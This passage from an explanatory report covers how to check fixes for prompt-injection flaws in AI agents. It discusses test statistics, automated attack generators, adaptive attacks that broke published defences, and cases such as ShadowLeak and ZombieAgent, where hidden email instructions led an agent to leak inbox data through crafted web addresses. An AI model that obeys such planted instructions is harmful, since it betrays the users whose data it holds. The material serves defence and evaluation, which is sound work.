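Testers can reduce the role of luck by repeating the attack, and a simple calculation shows how much a run of successes for the defence is worth. Suppose a repaired agent still obeys the attack with probability *p* on each run. The chance that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

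(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the test would have been more than 95%.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
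| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A fix that shows no failures in 300 runs could still fail about 1% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would succeed about ten times. The two skill repairs that cut successful attacks to zero in six runs could still fail as much as 39% of the time, even if the six models are treated as interchangeable.

The number of times a tester needs to repeat an attack after a fix depends on how often the attack worked before. If it worked half the time, five failures in a row are enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. If it worked 1% of the time, the tester needs 299 failures in a row.

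The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. None of the 720 attempts by Trajectory Labs to hijack Claude Code succeeded, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4% if the attempts are independent. But they covered only 72 scenarios. If attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 72 runs, and the bound rises to about 4%.

### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

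A large collection of practice attacks can also be less useful than its size suggests. Developers who train a model to resist injections often collect these attacks with an automated tool. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, with a tool of its own. Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, then tested the copies on 40 new tasks with three attack methods that were not used in training. The last column below gives the result for whichever of the three methods worked best.

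| Attack tool | Practice tasks broken | Successful attacks collected | Test tasks hijacked after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| PISmith | 69% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| PIPETTE's own tool | 71% | 8,299 | 8 of 40 (20%) |

The model trained on 7,132 attacks did worse than the one trained on 4,282. He and colleagues think this is because many of the attacks were rewordings of one another. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by repeating it on other tasks. Both published tools include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that the tool could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

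He and colleagues also sorted the attacks by technique and checked how well the techniques in each collection explained attacks of a new kind. The scores for both published tools stopped improving early. Their own tool, which earns an extra reward for a working attack that uses a new technique, kept improving. It also produced the largest collection and the most resistant model, so a large collection does no harm if it is varied.

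The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but thin. The gap between the two published tools is eight tasks out of 40. The researchers repeated the comparison with another model and another training method. PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four combinations, but apart from the headline case the differences were only one or two tasks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) also cautions that the percentages are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks, because simple attacks had already beaten the untrained model on all 40.

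Training can also make an agent look safer by making it less useful. With one combination of model and training method, the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40% to 15%. A test of a defence therefore needs to include legitimate tasks too, for the same reason that Garware's test needs a positive control.

### Defences that passed fixed tests

A defence that passes a fixed test can still fail against attacks adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attack success rates originally reported were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. For two defences that work by changing the prompt, the rate rose from as low as 1% on a benchmark's fixed attacks to more than 95%.

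The researchers allowed themselves a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how little computing power that would take. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later reported a similar pattern with smaller numbers. Defences that did very well against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones, in a test on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable.

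The newest results come from Google DeepMind's November 2026 paper, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Of the seven models tested, Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most resistant. Attacking agents controlled by three weaker Gemini models failed against it in all 100 scenarios within 150 attempts each. Agents controlled by Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full 320.

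A tester who had only the weaker attackers could have used those 100 failures to calculate an upper bound of 3% on the success rate. The stronger attacker then succeeded 13% of the time. The calculation was correct, but the bound applies only to attackers like those tested. A real product might do better, because Google's outer defences were off and the attackers only had to trigger an unrelated, often harmless tool call. A model might follow such an instruction but refuse a dangerous one.

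An attack can also fail because the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, tested its own defence with an adaptive attack tool. In most configurations the tool never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from and could not improve. The paper concludes that a failed run of this kind "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", which in Garware's terms makes the result inconclusive.

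At least one defence has held up under adaptive testing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which uses ordinary software to check each tool call against a set of rules. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. This fits the argument for enforcing rules outside the model. However, the researchers used one weak model and one handwritten attack, and they point out that nobody has tested this class of defence as thoroughly as the 12 that Nasr and colleagues broke.

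### Who can check a repair?

All of these tests require access to the product, and different people have very different amounts of it.

| Who checks | What they can examine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Code, logs, and the old and new versions | Has an interest in declaring the flaw fixed |
| The discoverer | The product's behaviour, with expert knowledge of the attack | Usually cannot see what changed in a hosted product |
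| An embedded evaluator | Whatever internal systems the vendor agrees to open | Depends on the vendor for access and perhaps for permission to publish |
| A user of open code | Every published version | Needs time and skill, and cannot see other people's logs |

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In principle, this is the best position for checking a fix to a hosted product, because the evaluator can read the fix, look for other ways to reach the same weakness, and search the logs for earlier attacks. How much the public learns depends on the evaluator's agreement with the company.

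When code is open, outsiders can check a fix themselves. Garware had no special access to PraisonAI, but could install each version, read the repair and look for other code that had the same flaw. Nothing ensures that anyone will do this, though, and PraisonAI's users had to wait for someone to notice the third and fourth files.

The person who discovers a flaw is often the most motivated to test the fix, because they know the weakness well and get credit for finding what the fix missed. Meged, for example, kept finding new openings through three rounds of fixes to Claude Code. But a discoverer may have no duty to retest after the bounty is paid, and may lose interest.

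### What a server-side fix hides

ShadowLeak was a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that carries out long research tasks. An email with hidden instructions could make Deep Research send out data from the user's Gmail inbox. The discoverers reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI notified them of the fix on 3 September, according to CIO Influence. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates the patch to early August. Both dates may be right if OpenAI fixed the flaw a month before telling the discoverers. Users have no dated release, so they cannot tell how long their inboxes were exposed.

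A related flaw followed almost immediately. Radware (2026), the security company that found both, named it ZombieAgent and noted its resemblance to ShadowLeak. By then ChatGPT would not add data to a web address. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* explains that the new attack got around this by spelling out the data with ready-made addresses. The July 2026 attack on Claude worked in much the same way. Radware reported ZombieAgent in September 2025, and OpenAI patched it in mid-December. Replaying an attack that relied on altered addresses would not have revealed the flaw.

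A server-side fix also removes the old version, so outsiders can no longer test it alongside the new one. If an attack stops working, they can't tell whether the vendor closed the route, added a filter that recognises one particular message, or changed the model for unrelated reasons, or whether the attempt was just unlucky. The vendor can also weaken the protection later without anyone else knowing. When a vendor says nothing, the public has only the discoverer's word that a fix exists. Meta, for example, had said nothing about the Muse repairs when NebuSec's account of them appeared.

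Outsiders can get some evidence of whether a fix worked by testing a hosted assistant on their own accounts, if the vendor's rules allow it. They can repeat the attack many times, vary its technique as well as its wording, and check that the assistant still performs a legitimate version of the task. They have to repeat these tests whenever the vendor changes the model, which it may do without announcing it.
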